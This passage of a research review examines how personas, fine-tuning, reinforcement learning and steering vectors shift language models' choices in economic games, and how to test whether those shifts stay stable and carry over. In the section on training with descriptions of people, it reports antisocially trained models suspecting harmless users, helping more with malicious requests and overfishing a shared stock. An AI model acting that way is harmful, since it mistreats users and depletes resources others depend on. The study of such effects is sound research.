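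The baseline may be weaker evidence of GPT-4o's preferences than it seems. The prompt for the dilemma includes a sample answer that encodes "cooperate first, return cooperation, defect after defection", and GPT-4o gave that answer nearly every time, regardless of the payoffs. When Lu and colleagues used the original human instructions instead, it cooperated after defection 95% of the time, up from 2%. Copying the sample would explain why GPT-4o didn't respond to the payoffs and why the self-interest persona failed, though GPT-4o followed that persona well in Horton and colleagues' dictator games.

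To summarise the choices, Lu and colleagues estimated the values of α, β and κ that fit them best.

| Parameter | People | GPT-4o | Self-interest: target | Self-interest: after training | Kantian: target | Kantian: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

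A guilt value above ½ predicts an even split of a fixed sum. GPT-4o's is 0.61, and it gave close to half as dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment. The other baseline values are less certain. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, summarises the same project but reports guilt of 0.67, envy of 0.18 and a Kantian weight indistinguishable from zero.

Kantian training moved κ most of the way to its target, but a lot of guilt remained. Self-interest training reduced guilt to roughly the human level but moved κ in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that either κ is hard to estimate when a model expects others to behave much as it does, or the training set was too small.

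The individual choices suggest that the self-interested model learned to repeat an answer more than to calculate its payoffs. It cooperated as first mover in every dilemma, even when its stated expectations implied that cooperating would earn about 27 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the selection of training examples, many of which had first-move cooperation as the right answer. The test also limits replies to 20 characters, which leaves no room for the step-by-step reasoning in those examples.

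It was even less self-interested in the other games. It gave money back in 55% of trust games, although keeping it always paid more. It rejected every offer in the most unequal ultimatum game, where accepting was worth 15 points and rejecting 10. Untrained GPT-4o accepted 54% of those offers. Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, came much closer to self-interest in these games without this training. They gave nothing back and accepted every offer.

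Some of the failure in the trust game may come from the prompt, which, as printed, gives contradictory accounts of when the second player gets to move. The wording of the training examples also mattered. A second self-interested model, trained without what Lu and colleagues call identity cues, gave money back 9% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained with them. They describe the effect of these cues as limited, which is hard to reconcile with such a large difference.

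The Kantian model responded to payoffs rather than cooperating out of fixed habit. In five of the six dilemmas, two players earn more on average if they always return cooperation than if they cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second. In the sixth, returning cooperation earns them 45 each, while the alternative pays one player 90 and the other 10, an average of 50. The model returned cooperation in 32% of games in the sixth dilemma and in every game in the other five.

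### Cars, prices and safety tests

Lu and colleagues also tested the trained models on decisions unlike those in the games. They asked how willing the models were, from 0 to 100, to buy a self-driving car that saves the most lives, even at the expense of its passengers. The self-interested model averaged 87.5 when the passengers were itself and a coworker, and 20 when they were itself and a family member. The Kantian model stayed at 66 or 67 in both cases. Lu and colleagues interpret these ratings as each model following its preference. But a self-interested buyer should want a car that protects its passengers, and the self-interested model rated that car about 1 with a coworker on board and 0 with a family member. The Kantian model's ratings of the life-saving car were also close to those of untrained GPT-4o, which were 66 and 71.

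The pricing experiment is harder to reconcile with the formula. Two copies of a model acted as competing sellers for 300 rounds, with three runs per condition. When both sellers charge 1.47, neither gains by changing its price alone. A monopolist would charge 1.93.

| Prompt emphasises | GPT-4o | Self-interested | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Exploring and undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

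The Kantian model's low prices conflict with the utility function used to generate its training examples, although Lu and colleagues consider them consistent with its training. If the other seller copied its price, the model would earn the most at the monopoly price, so any weight on that scenario should push its price above 1.47. The function doesn't include customers' losses. The model seems to have learned something other than the preference behind the examples, perhaps a general association between morality and fair prices.

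On safety tests, fine-tuning raised resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 0.22 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is best. Accuracy on a test of social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97 for questions with a clear answer, and factual accuracy hardly changed. Chen and colleagues attribute these gains to the Kantian model. Without the same scores for the self-interested model, readers can't tell whether the Kantian content produced the gains or any 400 worked calculations would have.

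### Rewarding choices as the model makes them

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025, first released in 2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi instead used reinforcement learning to train a model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect over many rounds. A deontological reward scored the action itself, and a utilitarian reward scored its consequences. The game paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the other player got 0. Under the social-welfare rule, the reward would equal the total payoff, which is 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 4 when only one player defects.

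Companies usually train models on human ratings of their answers, which leaves the values implicit. An explicit reward is easier to inspect and doesn't require collecting ratings. But what the model learns depends on which partner it plays against. One partner played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. Cooperating with such a partner is also the most profitable long-run strategy for a selfish player, so learning to cooperate with it is weak evidence of a moral preference.

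Tennant and colleagues also gave moral rewards to a model that had already learned a selfish strategy, and the model unlearned it. This is better evidence because the model started with plenty of room to change. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other games of the same simple form.

Later work has broadened the approach. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025), by the same researchers, proposes combining fixed moral rewards with rewards learned from data. *MoralReason* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to written moral dilemmas. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 in one model, and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657 in a separately trained model. Virtue ethics, which judges character, proved much harder to train and is also harder to reduce to a formula.

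### Training on descriptions of people

Training can change how a model treats others even when the training data contains no games. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI chatbots. They wrote four versions of each document, with the same task and setting but a different main motive: helping others (prosocial), exploiting others (antisocial), pursuing legitimate personal goals, or just finishing the task. Each of the four resulting collections had 12,358 training documents, totaling about 11 million words.

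The trained models endorsed the claims in their own documents. When asked to estimate the shares of users' motives, they assigned larger shares to the motive described in those documents, and the differences remained after a system message stated that the training material was false. Even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, models endorsed the antisocial account 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on ordinary web text alone.

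In the trust game, the model had $10 and chose how much to send to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some. Antisocial models expected less back than prosocial models and sent less to strangers. The smaller transfers alone are weak evidence about social preferences, because a purely selfish player also sends nothing if it expects nothing back. The dictator version is more informative because the other player can't return anything, though the transfer still triples. A self-interested player gives nothing, a player who wants equal payoffs gives $2 or $3, and a player who maximises the total gives all $10. Prosocial models gave more on average to a chatbot user than antisocial models did, but the three antisocial models differed considerably from one another, even though only their random seeds differed in training.

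A further comparison suggests that the antisocial models had not simply stopped caring about other people's money. After a record of ten exchanges in which the other player returned little, they sent that person $0.08. When a random device with the same record decided how much came back, they sent $7.19, more than the $5.40 that prosocial models sent. The other player kept whatever wasn't returned in both cases, so distrust of people can explain this difference, but a fixed weight on the other player's payoff can't.

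### More generous than a baseline of nothing

Antisocial training can also unexpectedly increase giving. With no record of the other player, both the prosocial and the antisocial Qwen models sent more than the original model did. An antisocial model can also give more than the original in a dictator game if the original gives nothing, because even an occasional dollar is then an increase.

Most likely, training on millions of words of prose disrupted the original model's tendency to keep the money, regardless of the prose's subject, and the motive in the documents then affected how much giving rose. Results from OLMo-3.1-32B, a second open model, fit this explanation. The original OLMo sent a stranger $2.30 in the trust game, so its giving could fall as well as rise. Prosocial training raised the amount to $3.40, and antisocial training lowered it to $1.10.

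The fair comparison is therefore between models trained on matched documents, because these models share the side effects of training. A researcher who compared antisocial Qwen only with the original model would wrongly conclude that training on documents about exploitation makes a model behave more kindly.

### No reminder, but no off switch

A trained preference takes up no space in the prompt, and nobody has to remember to include it. Training can also work where a prompt fails, as it did for GPT-4o's second moves in the dilemma. However, Lu and colleagues tried only one short persona for each preference, so a more explicit prompt might have worked. Removing a persona takes seconds, but undoing training requires restoring the old weights or training again.

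Training can also change behaviour unintentionally. Kumar and colleagues found that antisocial models attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. They were also more willing than the original model to help with malicious requests. In a simulated fishery, one antisocial model among four ordinary ones took 23 tons in the first month, when the sustainable share was 10 tons, and none of the 15 groups sustained the fish stock for a year. Training on stories of blameless misfortune did not produce the same suspicion of users, so gloomy text alone doesn't explain that suspicion.

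Even the intended change can have drawbacks. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can make models more cooperative but also easier for selfish players to exploit. A dictator game can't reveal this weakness because the other player makes no decisions.

A researcher who trains a preference into a model should also train a control model on examples of the same length and format but with a different target, and test both on tasks unrelated to money. It is worth training several copies of each, because the effect on dictator giving varied so much between Kumar and colleagues' antisocial copies that a single copy could have shown almost any effect.

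## Testing whether the steered preference is stable

If a model shares money because of a preference over payoffs, its choices should stay the same as long as the payoffs do. A researcher can test this by changing other parts of the experiment.

| Change | How to test it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Write at least five neutral versions of the game and run each with and without steering | The versions differ by more than chance allows |
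| Option order and labels | Show each pair of allocations in both orders, and swap the labels separately | The model follows the position or the letter instead of the payoffs |
| Stake and currency | Multiply every payoff by the same number, then change only the unit | The model switches options or gives a different share |
| Temperature and repeated runs | Repeat each prompt at a low temperature and at 1 | The most common answer changes |
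| Longer conversation | Ask the same question after 0, 10, 50 and 100 rounds of other talk | Steered choices drift back to the baseline |
| New model version | Rerun every prompt, steered and unsteered | The steering effect shrinks, disappears or reverses |

The stake test follows from Charness and Rabin's formula. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies both options' scores by ten, so the same option still scores higher.

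Suppose a model chooses (400, 400) over (600, 0) in 90% of runs when the equal split comes first and in 50% when it comes second. The average is 70%, and position moves the result by 20 points either way. A researcher who used only one order would report 90% or 50%, with no sign that order mattered. Labels need a separate test because, if the first option is always "A", a bias toward the letter can't be distinguished from a bias toward the first position.

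People would fail some of these tests too, as List's dictators did when he let them take a dollar. In Ma's 2024 study of personas, adding a similar option lowered giving in eight of eleven models. A failed test, whether by a person or a model, shows that fixed weights on payoffs don't fully explain the choices.

### Separating chance from wording

Suppose a researcher writes five neutral versions of the choice between (600, 0) and (400, 400) and runs each 100 times. The model picks the equal split 52, 61, 47, 70 and 55 times, an average of 57%.

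These counts would differ somewhat even if wording had no effect. The standard deviation to expect from chance is:

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The actual standard deviation is 8.9 points. We can check whether chance could explain the difference by dividing the sum of squared distances from the average (25 + 16 + 100 + 169 + 4 = 314) by the variance expected from chance (100 × 0.57 × 0.43 = 24.5), which gives 12.8. With five wordings, chance produces a value above 9.5 only 5% of the time, so wording probably matters. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the total variance leaves 78.5 − 24.5 = 54, so the standard deviation due to wording is about √54, or 7.3 points.

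This affects how precisely the researcher knows the baseline. The standard error is 2.2 points if the 500 answers are treated as independent, but 4.0 if the five wordings are treated as a sample of possible wordings. Running the same five wordings more often would hardly help. Using twenty wordings with 25 runs each would still take 500 runs and, if the wordings varied as much as these five, would reduce the standard error to about 2.8 points.

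A steering effect can be stable even if the baseline isn't. Suppose the same five wordings give 82, 88, 80, 92 and 83 equal splits with a fairness persona, which are increases of 30, 27, 33, 22 and 28 points over the baseline. The standard deviation of the increases is 4.1 points, less than the 6.1 expected from chance, so there is no sign that the effect depends on wording. The researcher can only see this by running every wording with and without the persona.

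### Temperature can change the average by itself

Suppose a model has a 70% probability of giving half and a 30% probability of giving nothing. At temperature 1, it gives 35% on average. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to 84% and 16%, so average giving rises to 42%. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the same change would lower average giving from 15% to 8%.

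This could explain why temperature had opposite effects in Ma's experiment. Giving rose with temperature in two Llama 3.1 models, fell in a Phi-3 model and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and did not change significantly in the other seven. A shift in the average is therefore weak evidence of instability. A change in the most common answer is stronger evidence, because temperature alone can't cause it when the model gives a one-word answer. Temperature can cause it if the model reasons at length first, since an early random word may change everything that follows.

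### System prompts, amounts and units

*Benevolent Dictators?* applies several of these tests to unsteered models from eight companies, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers wrote ten neutral instructions for dividing a sum and ran each ten times at temperature 1, for up to 100 answers per condition. They then varied one thing at a time:

- **System prompt:** none, three short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four long ones from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots
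- **Amount:** eight values, some with 10 or 20 decimal places
- **Unit:** eight units, including currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice

Most models centred on an even split throughout. The short system prompts changed little, except in Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, and Grok's prompt had a similar effect on those two. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. Companies write such prompts to govern a chatbot's general behaviour, so a researcher who tests a model through a company's app may also be measuring the effect of the company's instructions.

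Gemini was the least consistent. It gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. It also gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", a clear failure of the currency test. Claude stayed close to an even split in almost every condition.

The paper plots these shifts without giving their sizes, and it describes both DeepSeek and Llama as shifting in one place and as stable in another. Pooling ten wordings with ten runs of each also mixes the two sources of variation in the worked example above. Ten runs per wording is a small number for separating them. If a model gave half or nothing with equal probability, its average over ten runs would vary by about 8 percentage points by chance alone.

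### The same game from three perspectives

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models in allocation games and then tried to steer them. The model chose a share p of a pot to offer another player. If the other player refused, the model kept the whole pot, so a refusal could never lower its payoff.

They described the game in three ways. In the first-person version, they described a pot to divide "between us". In the Player A version, they described two players and told the model that it was Player A. In the adviser version, they asked the model to help Player A choose. The table gives the percentage offered, calculated from their regressions for answers without a rationale. It leaves out the effect of pot size, which was negligible.

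| Model | Adviser | First person | Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 |

Cook and colleagues call these preferences consistent, mainly because the size of the pot made no difference. But several models' preferences clearly changed with the wording. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 16% in one version and 44% in another, although it was the dictator in both.

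The adviser version changes the model's role and also adds a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, which makes it a rule prompt. Scout and the two Mistral Small models may make low offers only because they are following that rule.

### What the inequality parameters can show

To summarise the offers, Cook and colleagues used a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt introduced in 1999:

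v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the model keeps, the second is a penalty for being ahead, and the third is a penalty for being behind. This formula swaps α and β from Lu and colleagues' version, so α here corresponds to Charness and Rabin's ρ, and β to −σ. As with ρ, the best offer is half if α is above ½ and nothing if it is below.

Another parameter, λ, measures how random the model's choices are. The larger it is, the more often the model chooses an offer with a lower score. Cook and colleagues report logarithms, which the table converts back to ordinary values.

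| Model | α (ahead) | β (behind) | λ (randomness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |

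Gemma 3 has no estimates because it always offered nothing. For people, Cook and colleagues cite averages equivalent to 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β, but don't say whether they reversed those labels too. They conclude that every model in the table except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are.

The offers can't support such exact numbers, because the probability of each offer depends only on two ratios, (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ, which can't determine three parameters. For Phi 4, α = 0.99, β = 0.66 and λ = 0.16 predict the same offers as the published 1.48, 1.82 and 0.31. The data do show whether α is above ½, and it is for eight of the nine models. Both human figures are below ½, so the comparison with humans holds for being ahead but not for being behind.

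Choices where the total payoff varies would help test whether the steered preference is stable. With the published values, Phi 4 should prefer (200, 200) to (600, 200), giving up 400 of its own payoff with no benefit to anyone. At α = 0.99, it should narrowly prefer (600, 200).

Some models may also have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by noting that players commonly accept offers of around 40–50%, which matters in an ultimatum game but not here. So an even split could be an attempt to avoid rejection rather than a sign of inequality aversion. Leaving out the option to refuse would remove this ambiguity.

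### Hiding the game

Cook and colleagues next disguised the game as an ordinary business decision. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount of p. If the buyer refuses, the trader still gets the full market price elsewhere. In others, a landlord considers cutting a tenant's rent, or a traveller sells leftover yen to a friend or an acquaintance. A self-interested player still does best by choosing p = 0.

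Offers were generally lower than in the original game. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the trading and yen versions. OLMo 2 went from offering about half to suggesting a 22% rent cut. Phi 4 suggested a 16% rent cut but still recommended a discount of about 53% on the yen. Gemma 3's offer rose from nothing to a rent cut of about 13%.

The models' reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly by making them rely less on what they had learned about dictator and ultimatum games. If so, some of their apparent fairness is recall of published research. But the new stories also change who owns the money and how the parties know each other, and most of them make the model an adviser. Someone who would share a windfall with a stranger might still see no reason to give a currency buyer a discount. The disguise is therefore a harder test than rewording, and failing it is weaker evidence that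 the preference is unstable.

### Why biographies did so little

Cook and colleagues tested personas using 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, such as Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary with "Southern charm" and an occasional competitive streak. They collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The assigned persona explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but only 1% to 6% for the other six models.

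This doesn't necessarily contradict the near-perfect adherence that Horton and colleagues found with one-goal personas, because those prompts specify a preference much more directly than a biography does. "You only care about your own payoff" determines nearly every choice, but Kayla's biography doesn't specify how much of $510 she would share, so a model can play her faithfully and still offer half. Similarly, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, offered 45% and justified this by her professional values.

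The same difference helps explain why the control vectors, Cook and colleagues' term for steering vectors, did better than the personas. The researchers built the vectors from pairs of prompts about the currency trader, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". When models played the undisguised game, steering them in one direction moved offers towards zero, and steering them in the other moved offers towards half. Even Gemma 3 moved towards an equal split at extreme strengths, though strong steering can damage a model's answers in other ways.

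The vectors came from statements about how to treat payoffs, while the personas were life stories. A fair comparison of the methods would put the sentence about rational optimising in the prompt of one run and use the vector made from that sentence in another. The adviser results suggest that stating a goal would work on only some models, because OLMo 2 and Phi 4 still recommended offering about half after the reminder to maximise points.

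### Personas fade in long conversations

A persona prompt comes at the start of a conversation, and its influence may weaken as other text accumulates. Researchers often cite a 2024 finding of drift within eight rounds, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that this finding came from Llama 2 talking to itself.

Newer models also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Four models rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. The average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Repeating the full persona during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder by 22–27%.

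The most effective remedy slowed the decline by 87%. It used another model to spot which behaviours had faded and write a specific correction. In a dictator game, the equivalent would be telling the model to go back to maximising the total. That might keep its choices in line with the stated preference, but the correction would be a new rule prompt, so those choices wouldn't show that the original persona had lasted.

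In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used a method that suits economic games better. They gave seven models the personas of fictional characters and recorded conversations of more than 100 rounds. They then cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut. The models gradually behaved less like their characters and more as they did without a persona, especially when the conversation consisted of practical tasks. The conversations fitted comfortably within each model's context window, so the persona prompt was still available to the model.

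A researcher could insert a dictator game at each cut in the same way. The test also needs an unsteered model given the same conversation as a control, because the baseline may drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models without an assigned persona moved away from their usual assistant character during conversations about therapy or philosophy, but only slightly during coding and writing.

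None of these experiments on fading measured choices about money. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models kept to a persona when asked about it directly, even as it faded from their ordinary conversation. A dictator game is a direct question, so a stated preference might last longer there than the ADHD symptoms did.

Some studies use personas in repeated economic games. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) gave chatbots selfish and unselfish personas in trust games of up to six rounds, and found that the persona mattered more than the choice of chatbot. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) had four small models play 20 personas for 15 rounds, and two of the models cooperated in most sessions. But a player who changes course in a repeated game may be reacting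 to the partner, so these designs can't show whether the steered preference itself fades. A cleaner test is to have the model make a single dictator-game choice after an unrelated conversation.

### Contrary requests and new versions

None of these long-conversation studies directly tests whether a persona still affects the model after a request to act against it. A researcher could give a model the self-interested persona and later have the user write, "Please be fair to the other player." The experiment needs four conditions: with and without the persona, and with and without the request. If the model gives half after the request with or without the persona, the persona has lost its effect. If it gives 10% with the persona and 50% without, most of the effect remains. The same test works for steering vectors and training.

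Researchers should repeat the whole set of tests for each new model version, because even a minor update can change the baseline. Mistral Small 3.2 is the same size as 3.1 and mainly improved stability and instruction following, but first-person offers rose from 16% to 29%. A steering vector is a direction in one version's activations, so researchers should also rebuild it for the new version and choose its strength again.

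## Testing whether the preference carries over to other decisions

A model can pass all of these stability tests and still have learned only how to answer a dictator game. If steering makes it give half of $100 however the researcher words the question, the model may be putting more weight on the other player's payoff, or it may just be more likely to write "50". Both explanations predict the same answers in the original game, so the researcher has to test other decisions to tell them apart. An effect that also appears in those decisions is called transfer.

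Moving away from the original game gradually helps researchers see roughly where the effect disappears, if it does. They can first change only the payoffs, then try other games, including some that let the second player respond, and then test decisions that aren't games, such as whether to accept a job.

### Tasks that steering should leave alone

Steering can make a model less coherent or more likely to pick small numbers, and either change can be mistaken for the preference carrying over. Each test therefore needs a placebo, a similar task in which the steered preference shouldn't change the answer.

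When the test changes only the payoffs, the placebo can be a choice on which all four preferences agree. For example, the model could choose between (400, 400) and (0, 400), where the first number is its own payoff. The first option gives the model more money, a better position relative to the other player, a smaller gap and a larger total. A model steered towards any of the four preferences should choose it as often as it did before steering.

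Cook and colleagues used another game that would make a good placebo test for steering, though they ran it only on unsteered models. In the "pie game", one player divides a pot into two shares and the other player picks a share. Selfish and fair-minded dividers should both split the pot evenly, the selfish one because the other player will take the larger share. When Cook and colleagues described the game in the first person, eight models put between 50% and 56% in the second share on average. Gemma 3 split the pot evenly here but gave nothing as dictator, so its zeros weren't just a habit of writing small numbers. If a vector for self-interest also lowered the number in the pie game, it would probably be changing the number directly rather than the preference.

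For decisions outside games, the placebo can be a mistake that nobody should make, whatever they value. The job-search task below contains one.

### Changing the price of giving

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by reusing the vector they had built from a generous and a selfish version of the dictator prompt. They first applied it to dictator games in which each dollar the model gives up becomes either 25 cents or $4 for the recipient. Multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10 produced similar results.

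Changing the price separates preferences that look alike when a dollar given is a dollar received. Suppose the dictator gives up x out of 100 and the recipient gets m times x. While the dictator is ahead, each extra dollar given changes the score in Charness and Rabin's formula by:

ρm − (1 − ρ) = ρ(m + 1) − 1

Giving is worthwhile when ρ is above 1/(m + 1), where m is the multiplier. This threshold is 0.8 when m is 0.25 and 0.2 when m is 4. The two payoffs are equal when x is 100/(m + 1).

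| Player | Gives at 0.25 | Gives at 1 | Gives at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested or competitive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimises the gap | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Maximises the total | 0 | Any amount | 100 |
| Average human weights | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Always writes "50" | 50 | 50 | 50 |

As each dollar given becomes worth more to the recipient, a player who wants equal payoffs gives less, while a player who wants a large total gives more. So giving more isn't always a sign of the intended preference. At a multiplier of 0.25, every dollar given reduces the total by 75 cents, so a model steered towards social welfare should keep everything.

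Positive steering generally made Llama-3.1-8B more generous and negative steering made it less so. Zhang and colleagues show the distribution of answers at each multiplier but not the averages, which would help show whether the vector changed how the model values payoffs or pushed it towards answering "50". A moderate increase in ρ, say from 0.1 to 0.6, should change the decision when the multiplier is 4 but not when it is 0.25. If the vector raised giving by about the same amount at both multipliers, a push towards "50" would be the better explanation.

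### The same vector in other games

Zhang and colleagues then applied the vector, unchanged, to three games in which the model isn't the only one whose choice matters.

In the public goods game, four players have $20 each. A player's payoff is what they keep plus half of the group's total contribution. Contributing a dollar therefore costs the contributor 50 cents and gives each of the other three 50 cents. Self-interested and competitive players contribute nothing, and a player who maximises the total payoff contributes all $20. A difference-averse player tries to match what they expect the others to contribute, so their contribution depends on their beliefs as well as their preference.

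In the trust game, where any money sent triples, the model sent an average of 16.4% of its $100 without steering. Steering at a strength of 1 raised this to 43.2%, and steering at a strength of −1 lowered it to 2.8%.

In the trust game, positive steering added 27 percentage points and negative steering removed 14 of a possible 16. The increase is useful evidence because Llama already gave close to half as a dictator, so positive steering could hardly show an effect in the dictator game.

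Sending money in this game can also be selfish, since an investor who expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount expects to profit by sending everything. The vector may have made the model more generous or more optimistic about the other player. The dictator game with a multiplier of 4 helps separate these effects, because the recipient can't send anything back.

Offers in the ultimatum game are ambiguous too, because a proposer may offer more just to avoid rejection. The responder's role is a better test. The model states the smallest offer it would accept, and this is the only decision in these games where a larger number doesn't mean more money for someone else. A generous responder should accept almost anything, because refusing costs both players money. A difference-averse responder demands more, up to a third of the pot if σ is −1. Steering towards generosity should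 therefore lower the stated minimum, while a push towards "50" should raise it.

### Riddles, risk and time

Zhang and colleagues used three short riddles as a placebo, and steering barely changed the answers. The first was the bat-and-ball problem. The second was how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The correct answer is five minutes. The third was when lily pads that double daily cover half a lake if they cover all of it on day eight. The correct answer is day seven.

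The lily pad problem is a better check than it looks, because the tempting wrong answer, 4, is half of eight. A vector that made the model more inclined to halve things could lead it to answer 4.

However, steering has less effect when a model already gives the same answer almost every time. Suppose steering doubles the odds of a particular number. If the number's probability starts at 50%, it rises to 67%, but if it starts at 1%, it rises only to 2%. The same steering could greatly change a model's choices in a dictator game and leave its answers to a riddle almost unchanged. A fairer placebo would be a question on which the model's unsteered answers vary as much as they do in the game.

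The risk and time tasks come closer to testing whether the preference carries over to other decisions. In the risk task, the model divides $100 between a safe amount and a gamble that doubles the money or loses it with equal probability. In the time task, it divides $100 between today and an investment that returns 10% after a year. Nobody else receives anything in either task, so concern for another player is irrelevant.

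Zhang and colleagues included these tasks because people's social preferences may be correlated with their attitudes to risk and time, so they don't treat the tasks as placebos. They describe the results as consistent with such correlations. They plot the answers with and without steering but don't state the direction or size of any change.

A change in these tasks could mean that the vector represents something broader than altruism, such as a general attitude to money. It could also mean that the vector raises or lowers the number the model writes, regardless of what the number stands for. Asking for the safe amount instead of the amount at risk would test this second explanation. The equivalent test in the dictator game is to ask how much the model keeps instead of how much it gives.

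Researchers should decide in advance whether such a task is a transfer test or a placebo. Otherwise they could interpret a change as evidence of correlated preferences and no change as evidence that the vector is specific to social decisions, so no result would count against the vector.

### Fitting a mixture of personas to people

Researchers who want simulated subjects need a different kind of transfer, in which a model fitted to human choices in some games predicts human choices in others. Horton and colleagues tried this with their efficiency-minded, inequity-averse and self-interested personas.

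No single persona resembles people in general, so they treated the human players as a mixture of all three and chose the proportions that best matched human choices in the six dictator games. For GPT-4o, the weights are 0.37 efficient, 0.10 inequity-averse and 0.53 self-interested.

We can nearly reproduce these weights by hand. Suppose GPT-4o follows each persona perfectly and, when a persona is indifferent, chooses 400 each in Berk26 and the option that gives the other player 750 in Berk29. In Barc2, only the efficient persona chooses the second option, so the predicted share choosing it equals that persona's weight. Calculating the shares this way for all six games and minimising the squared errors gives weights of 0.37, 0.10 and 0.54. The table compares the predictions from the published weights with the human choices.

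| Game | Personas choosing the second option | Predicted share | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | Efficient | 37% | 48% |
| Barc8 | Efficient, inequity-averse | 47% | 33% |
| Berk15 | Efficient, inequity-averse | 47% | 73% |
| Berk23 | Inequity-averse | 10% | 0% |
| Berk26 | Efficient, inequity-averse | 47% | 22% |
| Berk29 | Efficient, self-interested | 90% | 69% |

The fit is rough even on the games used to fit the weights. The same personas choose the second option in Barc8, Berk15 and Berk26, so any mixture must predict the same share for all three, but the human shares range from 22% to 73%. The weights are also poor estimates of how many people hold each preference. For example, the inequity-averse persona's weight of 0.10 implies that some people would destroy everyone's money in Berk23, but nobody did.

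The main test used two-stage games that were not part of the fitting. In these games, Player A either settles for one allocation or lets Player B choose between two others. Using the mixture reduced the prediction error from 0.182 to 0.094, which is good evidence that the personas carry over to new decisions, at least for predicting people on average.

Some of the remaining error probably comes from reciprocity. Charness and Rabin's players were far less willing to sacrifice for A after A had turned down an even split, but none of the personas mentions how A behaved. If GPT-4o follows the personas literally, the mixture predicts the same share of sacrifices whether or not A turned down the split, and changing the weights can't produce the drop.

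### Agents built on irrelevant traits

With enough personas to choose from, a researcher can fit almost any set of human choices by chance. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells a model to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. This prompt could match human offers from a $20 dictator game perfectly, but it makes no sense in a $5 game. The prompt "You are self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 game equally well and still apply to the $5 game. Holding back some of the human data from the $20 game wouldn't reveal this difference, because both prompts would predict the held-back offers.

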